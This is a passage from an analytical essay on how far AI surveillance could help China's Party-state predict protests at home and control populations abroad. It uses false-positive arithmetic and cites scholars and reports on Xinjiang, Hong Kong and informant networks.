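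| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Organisers caught | Share of those flagged who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

At the lowest rate, the police in this city would have only about 200 people to investigate, a manageable number. In a country of 1.4 billion, the same rate would still produce about 140,000 false alarms. Stronger AI could also speed up the investigations. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human checks create a backlog, but a capable model could read all 10,000 suspects' messages in a day. The evidence could improve too. Xinjiang's police system has had to rely on indirect signs of disloyalty, such as electricity use, while Amodei imagines AI that draws conclusions from what people say to each other.

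Two of their other reasons for doubt would still apply with better models. People change their behaviour when they know what the police look for, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data, hiding unrest or exaggerating threats depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. In addition, no system can reliably detect a plan before someone makes it. AI is much better at identifying a known suspect than at picking out an unknown one, so it may help the police more after a protest than before it.

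Their historical examples are less convincing. They describe how China's Covid health codes wrongly confined people, and how officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from a protest in 2022. They see the sudden end of the zero-Covid policy later that year as the government retreating after setting its threshold too low. But the people who protested against the policy were mainly angry about lockdowns, which deliberately confined whole districts, and the economic cost was also pushing the government to change the policy.

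False alarms also restrain a government only if it minds accusing innocent people. In Xinjiang, the authorities detained huge numbers of people who had done nothing violent and still stayed in control. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iran's AI cameras did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026, but the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Armed drones could one day supply that force when prediction fails.

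Protest has not disappeared in China either. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites a monitoring project that has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. Most of the grievances the paper lists are local, such as unpaid wages and seized land. Surveillance has not stopped people from protesting, but the rise in dissent does not show that the Party is any closer to losing power.

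### Would the same methods work on foreigners?

Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that China's surveillance owes its effectiveness more to informants than to technology. He estimates that there are about 16 million informants (WBUR, 2024), or roughly one person in 90. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) describes how the state spreads the work among universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, and how a Party committee at each level coordinates it.

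The Party cannot threaten a Brazilian's job, read her school file or ask her neighbours to report on her, as it can with people in China. AI might replace some of these methods, and *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) finds that China is already handing more surveillance tasks to machines. With software that could break into any phone and understand any language, the Party would need fewer informants. But even if it knew what people abroad thought, it would still need some way to punish them, which usually means controlling the place where they live.

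Tibet and Xinjiang show that the Party can impose its system on people who speak other languages and do not want it. The Party had troops in both places first, and then took decades to build the control it has now. It built control much faster in Hong Kong, where it could use the existing police force and courts. In each case, surveillance helped the Party keep control of territory it already held, but it would be much less useful for winning new territory.

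An occupier would also face a problem the police in the earlier example did not, which is the number of opponents. Suppose 300,000 of the million people in an occupied city supported the resistance. The same 99% accurate system would correctly flag 297,000 of them and wrongly flag only 7,000 others. Nearly everyone flagged would be a real supporter, but there would be far too many to arrest, and better prediction would not help much with that. Armed machines might help, and so might propaganda that changed people's minds, though China's known propaganda campaigns abroad have mostly failed to find an audience.

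China would find it much easier to work through local rulers, who have their own police and informants. Carrozza and colleagues think AI surveillance will help established autocracies such as China less than it helps governments that are becoming more authoritarian, because those governments can now buy capabilities that China took decades to build. Better AI would make these systems more useful to such rulers, but a ruler who felt secure at home might need Beijing less.
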